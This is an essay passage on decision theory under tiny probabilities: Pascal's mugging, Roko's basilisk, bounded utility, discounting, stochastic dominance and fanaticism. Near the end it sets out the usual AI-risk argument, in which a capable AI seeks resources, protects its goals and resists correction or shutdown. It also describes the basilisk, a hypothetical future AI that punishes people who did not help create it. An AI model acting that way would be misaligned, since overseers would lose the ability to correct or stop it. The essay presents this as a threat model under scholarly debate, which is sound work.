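In the last column, a larger threat deserves less attention than a smaller one. Karnofsky thinks this is right. In his view, a threat to harm one person should worry us more than a threat to harm 100, which should worry us more than a threat to harm 3^^^3. He contrasts this with the common argument that even if there is a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless, an action estimated to be worth X is still worth 0.0001 × X. That argument reduces every estimate by the same factor, so a large enough X always outweighs the reduction.

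Karnofsky objects to treating rough figures as expected values, not to maximising expected value. He also says he trusts the intuition behind the adjustment more than the formula.

Good evidence can reverse much of the adjustment. If n independent estimates agree on X and each has a standard error of X, the variance of their average falls to X²/n. With X = 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1 after one estimate and 10 ÷ (1 + 100/100) = 5 after a hundred. The mugger's claim can't be checked this way, and a hundred articles repeating Roko's argument would not be independent estimates.

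**How strict is the prior?** Kaas, whose essay Yudkowsky's institute funded, was defending charities that try to prevent human extinction, but his criticism also matters for threats. He argues that the results in Karnofsky's examples come mainly from assuming a normal distribution (a bell curve), which almost rules out large values from the start. In such a distribution, a value 10 standard deviations from the mean is about 10^−22 times as likely as the mean.

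Larger surprises than that do occur. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's point that vaccinations in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than 4 standard deviations above the average is one in tens of thousands, and the chance of a value more than 7 above it is one in hundreds of billions.

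Kaas also imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if an extraordinary claim is true and is fair if the claim is false. He expects a few dozen heads in a row to start changing most people's minds. Under Karnofsky's prior, it would take more than 7,200 heads to make a value 100 standard deviations out as likely as an average one. Overcoming a leverage penalty of 1 in 3^^4 would take about 12 trillion.

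Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on charitable giving, objected in a comment on Karnofsky's post that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is the right prior for a case like the mugging. (In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, so very large values are less rare than in a normal distribution.) Karnofsky replied that these were better approximations than Ord thought and that most of his own argument didn't depend on them. In a later comment, which Kaas quotes, he said the crucial question was whether the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises.

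Kaas gives an example in which the probability falls faster than the impact grows. The smallest possible impact is 10, and the chance of an impact of at least X is (10/X)^1.5. That chance is 1 in 1,000 for an impact of 1,000 and 1 in a million for an impact of 100,000, so multiplying each chance by its impact gives 1 and 0.1. If the exponent were 0.5, the chances would be 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and the products would be 100 and 1,000. Both priors make larger impacts less likely, but only the first would stop a mugger from gaining by naming a larger number.

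The result depends on the average of the prior. A very rough estimate contains almost no information, so the adjustment leaves a person close to what she expected before she heard it. In Karnofsky's example she expected 0, so the mugger's offer is worth almost nothing. If the prior has an exponent of 0.5, the average impact is already infinite, and she still expects an infinite impact even if she ignores the mugger. This is de Blanc's problem again, and shrinking the estimate can't solve it.

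The same doubt can also be counted twice. Kaas says that an estimate that already accounts for how rare such large effects are shouldn't be reduced again for the same reason. When Bostrom's Pascal says there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, he has presumably allowed for the strangeness of the story. Karnofsky's method would help Pascal choose that number, but gives him no reason to lower it afterwards.

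Karnofsky's adjustment applies to the basilisk as well as the mugger, because it depends on how rough an estimate is, not on who made it or who would suffer. Any figure for the value of appeasing a future AI is at least as rough as the mugger's. But the prior is hard to justify. Karnofsky would base it on a person's experience of what her actions usually achieve, but Kaas objects that nobody has observed effects lasting longer than a human lifetime. A donor may know from experience that a small gift rarely changes the world, but she can't learn that way whether failing to give leads to punishment centuries later, because her life so far would be equally likely to be uneventful whether or not it does.

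### A large threat as evidence of lying

A mugger who wants money has a reason to exaggerate. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* described how he would react to threats from someone demanding 5,000 dollars. He would worry about a threat to kill one person and very slightly less about a threat to kill ten. A threat to kill 1,000 would worry him about a tenth as much, and he would ignore a threat to kill a million. He concluded that beyond some point, credibility falls faster than the threat grows.

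This is a good description of how people treat ordinary criminals, but a mugger's motive for lying can't make credibility fall that fast forever. By Bayes' rule,

odds that he can do it, after he names N = odds before × (chance that someone with this power would name N ÷ chance that a liar would name N)

Suppose someone who really had the power would be certain to name N. A liar's chance of naming N can't be more than 1, so hearing the number can't lower the odds that the mugger is honest. If word spreads that enormous numbers work, and a liar's chance of naming N rises from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, the odds after hearing N are nine times lower than they would otherwise have been. For N = 3^^4, dividing by nine makes no visible difference to the expected number of deaths.

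The doubter can argue instead that someone with such powers would be unlikely to make this threat, since he could presumably get five dollars more easily. But this offsets the stake only if the chance of his asking falls about as fast as N rises. Someone who could kill 3^^5 people would have to be less likely to ask for five dollars than someone who could kill 3^^4, by a factor too large to write out. Possible motives for asking, such as greed or boredom, don't seem to depend on computing power in that way.

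Other commenters disagreed about whether a real wizard would exaggerate. One thought he might, since a threat ten times larger could get him six or ten dollars instead of five. Another replied that someone who really could kill 3^^^3 people would not need to exaggerate, because the true number is frightening enough. The answer makes little difference to the victim, since the same calculation still favors paying a man who can kill only a tenth of 3^^^3 people.

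Yudkowsky himself replied that events don't become less likely because they would be worse. Before the first atomic bomb, physicists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They would have been wrong to skip the calculation because a disaster killing so many people seemed improbable. Nobody was using the danger to get money from them, so its size was no evidence that anyone was lying.

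The basilisk is closer to the bomb than to the mugger, because the AI hasn't said anything that the donor could suspect of being a lie. She can frighten herself by imagining a machine that would punish her and then imagining a worse punishment. Roko also had little to gain by exaggerating the threat, since he was urging people not to build such an AI.

A fundraiser who used the basilisk to ask for donations would have the same motive to lie as the mugger, so a potential donor should distrust any figure he gave for the size of the punishment. But she would learn less from catching him in a lie than from catching the mugger in one. The mugger's threat depends on his own powers and intentions, so if he is bluffing, there is no threat. A future AI's actions don't depend on the fundraiser's honesty, so after catching him in a lie, the donor would still have whatever credence in the basilisk she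 had before she met him.

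## Should a rational person ignore tiny probabilities or limit what can be at stake?

A doubter who can't justify a lower credence in the threat may still reject the decision rule that makes her credence a reason to pay. She could limit how bad any outcome can be, ignore very improbable outcomes, or adopt a weaker rule that leaves her free to refuse. Each option defeats the mugger's argument in at least some cases. But each also affects choices that don't involve muggers, and some philosophers think the results are worse than accepting that tiny chances can outweigh everything else.

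### Bounded utility

A utility function is bounded if its values stay between an upper and a lower limit. If the lower limit is U units below the present, a threat given credence p adds at most p × U to the expected loss from refusing, whatever number the mugger names. A bound also avoids the undefined sums in de Blanc's theorem.

Suppose a victim counts N deaths as a loss of N × U ÷ (N + U) units, where U is a trillion. In ordinary disasters, each death counts as almost exactly one unit, but the total loss levels off once N is well above a trillion. The table uses a credence of 1 in 10^18.

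| Deaths threatened | Loss in units | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10^−15 |
| 1 trillion | 500 billion | 0.0000005 |
| 10^15 | 999 billion | 0.000001 |
| 3^^4 | 1 trillion | 0.000001 |

If five dollars matters to her as much as a thousandth of a life, or 0.001 units, she should refuse all of these demands. She should refuse to pay five dollars to avert any threat to which she assigns a probability below 1 in 10^15.

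Some standard foundations of expected utility theory already require utility to be bounded. The statistician Leonard Savage derived the theory from axioms about preferences, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that those axioms imply bounded utility. The St. Petersburg game shows why unbounded utility causes trouble. It pays 2 units of utility with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and the game is better than any of its prizes, which are all finite. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out that this breaks the very plausible rule that if one gamble is better than every possible result of another, it is the better gamble. By that rule, the St. Petersburg game would be better than itself. An upper limit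 on utility rules out the game because its prizes could not keep doubling.

A limit on how much an outcome can be worth doesn't have to change how someone ranks outcomes that are certain. In the comments on Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post about Pascal's mugging, one reader imagines a choice between curing 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer and curing 1,000,000 while receiving a dollar. The reader worries that a person close to her limit would take the dollar. Another reader answers that she can value each outcome without a limit and then squeeze those values into a finite range, keeping them in the same order. She would still cure the extra person, and only her choices between gambles would change.

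Under the formula above, raising a death toll from 10^15 to 10^18 counts for slightly less than the first billion deaths. The victim should also prefer a 99.8% chance of 10^30 deaths to the certainty of 10^15, because the gamble has an expected loss of 998 billion units, compared with 999 billion for the certainty. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even harder to accept than an upper one, since they think another year of misery doesn't become less bad because there has already been so much.

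An upper limit makes people absurdly cautious instead. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to it. Beckstead and Thomas offer her two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Gamble B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

She should choose A, because the extra years add less than the extra second takes away.

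If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, her decisions also depend on places she can't affect. If there was enough happiness in remote galaxies long ago, the world's value would already be close to its upper limit, and greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty would hardly matter. She could apply the limit only to the difference her own act makes, as the formula for deaths does, but philosophers have objected to that idea too.

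The mugger can also make threats that stay within the limit. If U is a trillion, someone who gives a threat a credence of 1 in a billion faces an expected loss of up to 1,000 units, or 1,000 lives. The mugger could instead claim to have made a virus that will kill a billion people. If she gives that claim a credence of 1 in 100 billion, her expected loss is about 0.01 units, ten times what five dollars is worth to her. The limit makes almost no difference in this case because a billion is far below it. One of Sotala's readers concluded that a bound on utility only limits what the mugger can offer.

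She could lower U to a million, and a credence of 1 in a billion would then be too small to make her pay five dollars. But the death of all 8 billion people on Earth would then count as less than twice as bad as the death of one million.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea, calls it Nicolausian discounting. If the threshold is 1 in a billion and the victim thinks the probability that the mugger's threat is real is 1 in 10^18, she ignores him however many people he threatens.

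The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends discounting by arguing that people have limited time and can't calculate exact probabilities, so any rule for making decisions must allow a margin of error. Everyone may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and a margin of error lets them also ignore outcomes with a probability close enough to zero.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) objects that the same argument can be repeated until people may ignore everything. If the margin is 1 in a million, the new rule lets people ignore anything less likely than that. But the new rule is also a rule for making decisions, so it needs its own margin, which raises the threshold to 2 in a million, then 3, and so on.

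Smith's own version wouldn't help the mugger's victim anyway. According to Wilkinson, Smith prefers to let the threshold vary, and to set it below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes. The victim is considering only two, that the mugger carries out his threat and that he doesn't, so Smith's version doesn't let her ignore either. Smith was mainly concerned with games like St. Petersburg, which have infinitely many outcomes.

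Monton's argument depends on how short life is. A common defence of maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run, since the average result of a gamble almost certainly approaches its expected value after enough repetitions. But people live only once, and not for long enough to repeat a gamble with odds of 1 in 10^18 enough times to expect a win.

Sotala works this out with numbers. Someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, with a 1 in 10^21 chance that he can and will do it. A person who accepted one such offer every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion trades. The chance that none of them ever paid off would be 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability if one would expect the event to happen less than once in a lifetime of such deals. In his example, a person has 1,000 units of time and can repeat any of three actions:

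| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of paying off | Expected utility per attempt | Expected successes in a lifetime | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | unimaginably large | 0.0000000000033 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

Expected utility theory recommends B, which will almost certainly never pay. Sotala's rule recommends C.

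Wilkinson accepts that the shortness of a life gives people some reason to ignore long shots when they are deciding for their own sake. He thinks this argument is weaker for moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if all of them take long shots, some will succeed. On this view, someone who fears punishment by the basilisk has a stronger reason to ignore the threat than the mugger's victim, who is worried about strangers. But Wilkinson's reply works only for gambles that succeed or fail independently. If no AI ever punishes anyone for failing to help, every donor who was afraid of the basilisk will have paid for nothing, however many there are.

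Sotala admits that "less than once in a lifetime" is too high a threshold for ignoring a risk, because it would mean not wearing a seat belt. It would also rule out fire insurance, because at 1 chance in 1,000 a year, a homeowner should expect only 0.06 fires in 60 years. He suggests a lower threshold for people who are more averse to risk, but says he is stuck on how to choose the number. One reader complains that simply picking a lower threshold defines the problem away "by fiat".

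A sharp threshold also produces sudden reversals. Under such a threshold, the reader continues, someone who expects to live for 80 years should ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years but devote her life to preventing one that happens every 79.99. Another reply is that nobody knows how long they will live, so concern could fade gradually as the event becomes rarer. But if the stake is large enough, gradual fading only moves the sudden change to a lower probability.

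If a person ignores every outcome below some probability threshold, her choices can depend on how finely she divides the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and she is offered an even chance of ten more years of happy life. If those years could go in a million equally likely ways, each way has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so she should ignore all of them and treat the offer as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a fatal flaw in the usual version of discounting small probabilities.

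They repair it with a rule they call tail discounting. A person ranks the outcomes from worst to best, rather than judging each one separately, and sets aside those at either end where the total chance of doing at least that badly or that well is below the threshold. She compares the options by their expected value in the remaining cases and uses the extremes only to break ties. The ten happy years now count, because the chance of getting something at least that good is one half. The mugger's threat still doesn't count, because dividing the deaths into finer cases can't raise their total probability above 1 in 10^18.

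Tail discounting makes the threshold more peculiar. Suppose one option would create 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold, and another would create a single life with a probability just above it. The first option is then no better than the second, even if the two probabilities differ by only trillionths of a percent. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any certain good, so a mugger who can raise his victim's credence in his promise slightly above the threshold can take everything she has by promising enough.

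Ignoring tiny probabilities can be a mistake when many small risks add up. One of Sotala's readers imagines that an unhealthy diet adds a 1 in a million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers each disease separately ignores them all because each is so unlikely, and eats badly, even though her chance of getting at least one is about 63% if the diseases are independent. Tail discounting gives the right answer if she makes a single decision about her diet, but not if each meal adds a tiny risk and she decides one meal at a time.

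Another reader proposes an "inverse lottery" to exploit people who ignore small risks. Ten thousand people receive a ticket. One of them must pay 20,000 dollars, and the rest get 1 dollar each. A ticket loses about a dollar on average, but a person who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance will accept one. The organiser collects 20,000 dollars, pays out 9,999 and keeps 10,001.

Yoaav Isaacs also rejects discounting tiny probabilities in "Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected". A defender of discounting can reply that seat belts and healthy food help many people over a lifetime, while paying muggers will never help anyone, so the threshold for ignoring a probability should lie between the two. This is a sensible policy for an individual, but it requires her to group similar decisions together, and the result can depend on how she groups them.

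### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule that neither ignores small probabilities nor limits value. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Wilkinson illustrates this with two gambles:

| | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 2 |
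|---|---|---|
| Gamble A: 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gamble B: 2 with probability 1/3, 1 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

B dominates A, so nobody should choose A. Tarsney proposes that rationality requires people to reject dominated options but otherwise leaves them free to choose.

Paying the mugger gives the victim a better chance of avoiding an enormous number of deaths, but refusing gives her a better chance of losing nothing, since paying is certain to leave her five dollars poorer. Neither option dominates, so she may either pay or refuse. Tarsney thinks this is the right result because he considers long shots like these optional rather than irrational.

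The rule seems much too weak at first, because it would allow someone to save one life for certain instead of taking a 99% chance of saving a million. Tarsney answers that people are usually uncertain about far more than the results of their own choices. A young woman choosing a pension fund, for example, cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on what else she will own. Similarly, someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there will be, whatever she does. This background uncertainty can make one option dominate another when it otherwise wouldn't.

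Saving one life for certain can be dominated by a small chance, e, of saving an enormous number, meaning that the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every target for the total value in the world. Saving one life makes the difference only if the world would otherwise have missed the target by less than one life. The gamble makes the difference if the world would otherwise have missed by any ordinary amount and the gamble succeeds, which has probability e. If the value of the rest of the world is uncertain over a wide enough range, missing by less than one life is so unlikely that the gamble is more likely to make the difference, whatever the target.

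Wilkinson gives a condition for backgrounds that follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but gives extreme values a much higher probability. Its width can be measured by the distance from the centre within which half of the probability lies. If the gamble has a probability e of paying off, a distance of 1/e lives is enough for it to dominate. A distance of 1,000 lives is therefore enough for a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a distance of about 10^18 lives is enough for a 1 in 10^18 chance. If the background has the same shape but is much narrower, a person may choose either option.

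The smaller the chance, the more uncertain a person has to be about the world before the rule requires her to take it. Tarsney uses this to separate ordinary risks from Pascal's mugging without choosing a threshold. The victim with a simplicity prior gave the mugger's claim a credence of about 10^−301,045, and no plausible uncertainty about the world is wide enough for the rule to require her to pay at those odds.

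The rule gives less protection at more moderate odds. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is enough to settle many choices that involve a chance of 1 in a billion, and probably many that involve much smaller chances. A victim with a credence of 1 in a billion might therefore have to pay. Someone who feared the basilisk only for her own sake would be freer to refuse, since she would have no reason to consider happiness on other planets.

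On Tarsney's view, ignorance about distant planets can affect what people should do here, which he grants is implausible at first sight. To reject his conclusion, one has to reject stochastic dominance, which even most critics of expected utility theory accept, or deny that the total value in the world matters.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of comparing gambles has a serious drawback. In their story, someone on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of giving her ten years. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

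| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^−22 |

Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has given up a certain year for almost certain death that night. There are three ways to respond:

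- **Recklessness.** She accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. In general, for any certain good and any chance above zero, there is a prize large enough to make the chance better. This is almost exactly what Wilkinson and others call fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** She refuses one of the trades. Somewhere in the series, she thinks that no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny reduction in the chance of getting it.
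- **Giving up transitivity.** She denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

Bounded utility and tail discounting are both forms of timidity, but they refuse different trades. If a person offered the trades has utility limited to a trillion units, and the same formula applies to years as to deaths, she accepts fifteen trades and refuses the sixteenth, which leaves her a 98.5% chance of 10^15 years. Tail discounting protects her from the mugger but still lets her take extreme risks. If she ignores chances below 1 in a billion, she accepts 20,712 trades before stopping, and has about one chance in a billion of living past the night.

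Rejecting transitivity lets her keep every intuition about the story, but leaves her with no consistent ranking to act on. If she also thinks the last ticket is worse than the first, she would give up a little to swap it back, and the devil could start again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, though they say their paradox is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously.

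Their main argument against timidity concerns a raffle. One option gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine has the same chance of being activated and saves 10,000, or 999 in the 1% of cases when it malfunctions. The next saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. If activated, each machine will almost certainly save ten times as many people as the one before, and at worst it saves one fewer. After 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10^1,003 people, or nobody if it malfunctions. The original machine gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, while this one gives a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. A timid theory implies that, in some case of this kind, the chance of saving the vast number is no better.

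Recklessness also leads to problems. As we saw, unbounded utility makes the St. Petersburg game better than any of its prizes, and Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person faces a similar problem even if she rejects expected utility theory. They also show how a willingness to gamble on large finite prizes leads back to Pascal's original wager. If a tiny chance of enough happy years is better than any guaranteed finite life, the same chance of infinitely many must be better still. A person who accepts this will choose any chance of eternal happiness, however small, over any finite good.

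They imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. It can use its resources to build a wonderful but finite society or to look for a way to achieve infinite value. If it accepts this reasoning, it will probably choose the research and continue even as the results become more discouraging, because no failure would ever reduce the chance to exactly zero.

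A person who rejects recklessness might still have to act recklessly because she isn't sure she is right. Suppose she is 99.9% confident in a theory that limits value and gives 0.1% to a theory that doesn't. If she treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and weights the theories by her confidence, her overall utility function is

0.999 × (bounded utility) + 0.001 × (unbounded utility)

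The sum has no limit, so a large enough stake will outweigh her doubts about the theory as well. Kaas made a similar point about averaging a strict prior with a generous one. Beckstead and Thomas think one could also take this as a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, and then a 0.1% doubt would have no effect.

### The case for fanaticism

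Wilkinson thinks people should accept fanaticism. His main example is a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to one will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies whether positronium, an exotic form of matter, could run computers in the distant future, which might allow infinitely many happy lives. The chance that a donation to it makes the difference could be 1 in 10^100. His intuition is to save the life, but he concludes that donating to the research is better. He thinks the same about a tiny chance of a large enough finite number of lives.

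He begins by asking how far anyone should trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people often treat 1% as zero, their feeling that a probability of 1 in 10^100 should count for nothing is weak evidence that it should. But these experiments don't show that the feeling is wrong, since people who mistakenly ignore a 1% risk may still be right to ignore a far smaller one.

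His next argument assumes that multiplying every outcome in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. Bounded utility breaks this rule. Under the formula used earlier, a 90% chance of saving two people is better than saving one person for certain. But saving 10^15 people for certain is worth 999 billion units, while a 90% chance of saving 2 × 10^15 is worth only 900 billion, so the certain option becomes better.

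Wilkinson agrees that it can be reasonable to become more cautious as sums of money grow, because a poor person needs an extra dollar more than a rich one does. He denies that this applies to lives, since each additional life is worth as much as the last. This is a good reply to someone who says that later lives matter less, but it is less effective against someone who values all lives equally and still thinks people should take fewer risks when more lives are at stake.

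Other views that reject fanaticism can keep the multiplication rule, as discounting does. Wilkinson argues that if they do, they must give enormous importance to tiny differences in probability, as tail discounting does with its sudden change at the threshold.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson thinks his strongest arguments are those about events nobody can change. If utility has a limit, the world's distance from that limit depends partly on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. A donor might therefore need to study Egyptology before choosing between two charities, even though neither can do anything for the ancient Egyptians.

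Suppose a donor avoids this by adopting a rule that her choice never changes when the same amount of past happiness is added to every outcome. Suppose she also rejects fanaticism, so she thinks some chances are so tiny that no prize at those odds is better than saving one life. Wilkinson's other example is the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that historians know even less about than they do about Egypt. If her uncertainty about how well people lived there is wide enough, Tarsney's result applies, and the long shot is better than saving the life by stochastic dominance.

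But if she spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how well people had lived, her uncertainty would disappear. By her own rule, she would then decide that the long shot was no better, whatever she had discovered. She knows this before she starts, yet she must choose the long shot unless she does the research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism itself.

The example works only if the distribution of past happiness gives some probability to amounts of any size. No real Bronze Age civilisation could have contained unlimited happiness, and Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out a troublesome distribution there. Ruling one out for the universe as a whole is harder, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on an unrealistic view of history.

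Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity partly on the grounds that distant, unaffected lives shouldn't change which option is better here. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) calls the general version of this idea separability and shows that fanatics can't hold it either.

His example uses lotteries that create happy lives. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and also tosses a bonus coin once. Lottery W ignores the bonus coin and creates 2 lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y depend on both coins.

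| | Bonus heads, toss 1 | Bonus heads, toss 2 | Bonus heads, toss 3 | Bonus tails, toss 1 | Bonus tails, toss 2 | Bonus tails, toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X and Y each give 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 lives with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8 and so on. W gives 2, 4, 8 and so on with the same probabilities, so it stochastically dominates both. If distant lives make no difference, running W both here and in another galaxy must be better than running X here and Y there. But the last two rows of the table are identical, so the two plans create the same number of lives however the coins land, and neither can be better than the other.

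Russell finds a similar conflict between fanaticism and the general principle behind the Indus Valley argument, which concerns what people should do when they know what they would conclude after learning more. But he says restricted versions of both principles can still support fanaticism. His example therefore shows only that a fanatic can't defend the view by saying that unaffected events never matter, not that fanaticism is false. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds every consistent view very strange.

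### What philosophers now defend

No answer is generally accepted. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, Monton defends discounting, and Tarsney's view makes the most extreme gambles optional. Beckstead and Thomas find every way out of their paradox deeply unpalatable. *Ethics*, which published Wilkinson's article, also published Bottomley and Williamson's (2024) *On the Offense against Fanaticism* in January 2025.

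According to a forum summary of Petra Kosonen's working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, she agrees that ignoring very small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging. But she argues that someone who ignores them can still have reason to give great weight to the far future. This approach excludes a cause only if its chance of success is very small, and a large stake doesn't make that chance small.

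Fanaticism doesn't necessarily require anyone to pay the mugger either. Under Wilkinson's definition, some prize is large enough to make up for any fixed probability, however small. The mugger's probability need not stay fixed, so a fanatic can still refuse if her credence in the threat falls as fast as the threat grows.

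## Is the ordinary case for taking AI risk seriously a Pascal's wager?

The usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't involve punishment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two ways in which AI might lead to human extinction. People might use it to make weapons, such as a new pathogen, or a very capable system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. The reasoning behind the second possibility, which gets more attention, runs roughly as follows:

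1. It is hard to specify exactly what people want an AI to do, so its goals may differ from the ones they intended.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running, to gain resources and to protect the goal from changes.
3. An AI that can improve itself might quickly become far more capable than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing, it may resist their attempts to correct it or shut it down.
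5. If it is much more capable than they are, they may be unable to stop it.

Critics dispute every step. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

Some critics go further and call the whole argument a Pascal's wager. They may mean that the probability of disaster is tiny and the risk seems important only because the disaster would be so large. Or they may mean that nobody has a basis for any estimate of the probability, large or small. A reply to one objection often doesn't answer the other.

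### Pascal's scams

In 2012 the computer scientist Nick Szabo warned against "Pascal's scams", his name for movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. *Probability* (2013), a blog post that reproduces the beginning of his essay, gives his example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1 billion dollars. Someone who cares only about expected value should put in up to nearly 1 million dollars' worth of effort for that chance. Szabo argues that this makes sense in a lottery with known odds, but that elsewhere a low probability almost always reflects poor evidence. With poor evidence, people can't tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a billion chance, which would justify only a dollar's worth of effort for the same prize.

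According to *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal’s Scams*, a forum discussion of the essay, Szabo confirmed that he meant "singularitarians", people who expect machines more intelligent than humans to transform the world. He had also written that thinking up a "quasi-plausible" catastrophe doesn't oblige sceptics to disprove it or pay to prevent it.

This is a better criticism than complaining that the odds are long, because it explains why the calculation can mislead even someone who gets the arithmetic right. But being unable to tell two probabilities apart doesn't make a risk negligible. Someone who thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right has an overall credence of about 1 in 2,000, because the smaller figure adds almost nothing to the average. The prize is still worth 500,000 dollars to her. She would have to think the larger figure had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right for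 her credence to fall to about 1 in a million.

Szabo also says that when evidence is poor, a little more of it can change a probability greatly. He first says it is as likely to raise the probability by some factor as to lower it by the same factor, then adds that it is more likely to lower it. For a consistent reasoner, only the second statement can be right. Suppose the factor is 10 and her credence is p. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, her credence after seeing the evidence would average (10p + 0.1p) ÷ 2 = 5.05p, so she should already be five times as confident as she is. The average stays at p only if the credence falls 10 times out of 11:

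(1/11 × 10p) + (10/11 × 0.1p) = p

So a person with a small, poorly supported credence should usually expect it to shrink as she learns more. But she can't lower it in advance on that basis, because her current credence is an average that already includes the one case in eleven in which it rises. It is sensible to look for evidence, if there is any to find, before making a large commitment.

Other critics' main concern is political. They can grant that 10% is a large probability and still oppose basing laws on a figure reached by reasoning alone, with no record of past cases to check it against. Listing eminent scientists who believe the figure doesn't satisfy them, because expert opinion isn't the data they want.

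### A large payoff is not the mistake

Yudkowsky had replied to the complaint about long odds three years before Szabo's essay. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal’s wager fallacy fallacy*, discusses cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. When someone says that cryonics could bring a thousand extra years of life, someone else says that this sounds like Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky thinks the second person is reasoning like this:

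1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
2. So the argument for it would work even if the probability were tiny.
3. So the probability is tiny.
4. So there is no point in thinking about it.

The third line doesn't follow from the second. A large payoff would also outweigh a probability of one half, and its size isn't evidence about which probability is correct. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* argues that Pascal's argument fails because the Christian God is extremely improbable and other equally improbable gods would punish the same choice. Critics should therefore look for those two faults instead of reacting to the size of the payoff.

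Yudkowsky is right about the logic, but his reply shows only that the comparison with Pascal isn't evidence of a low probability. He then says that cryonics deserves a significant probability "purely on merit", which a critic would deny. A critic would deny this of AI risk too, so anyone who wants to show that the risk is substantial still has to defend the five steps.

*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, a blog post, suggests that people call an argument a Pascal's wager mainly when its conclusion would require them to change how they live. Its author has never heard the label applied to the worry that the war in Ukraine might lead to nuclear war. The post adds that invoking Pascal's mugging doesn't make it fine to play Russian roulette as long as the gun has more than ten chambers.

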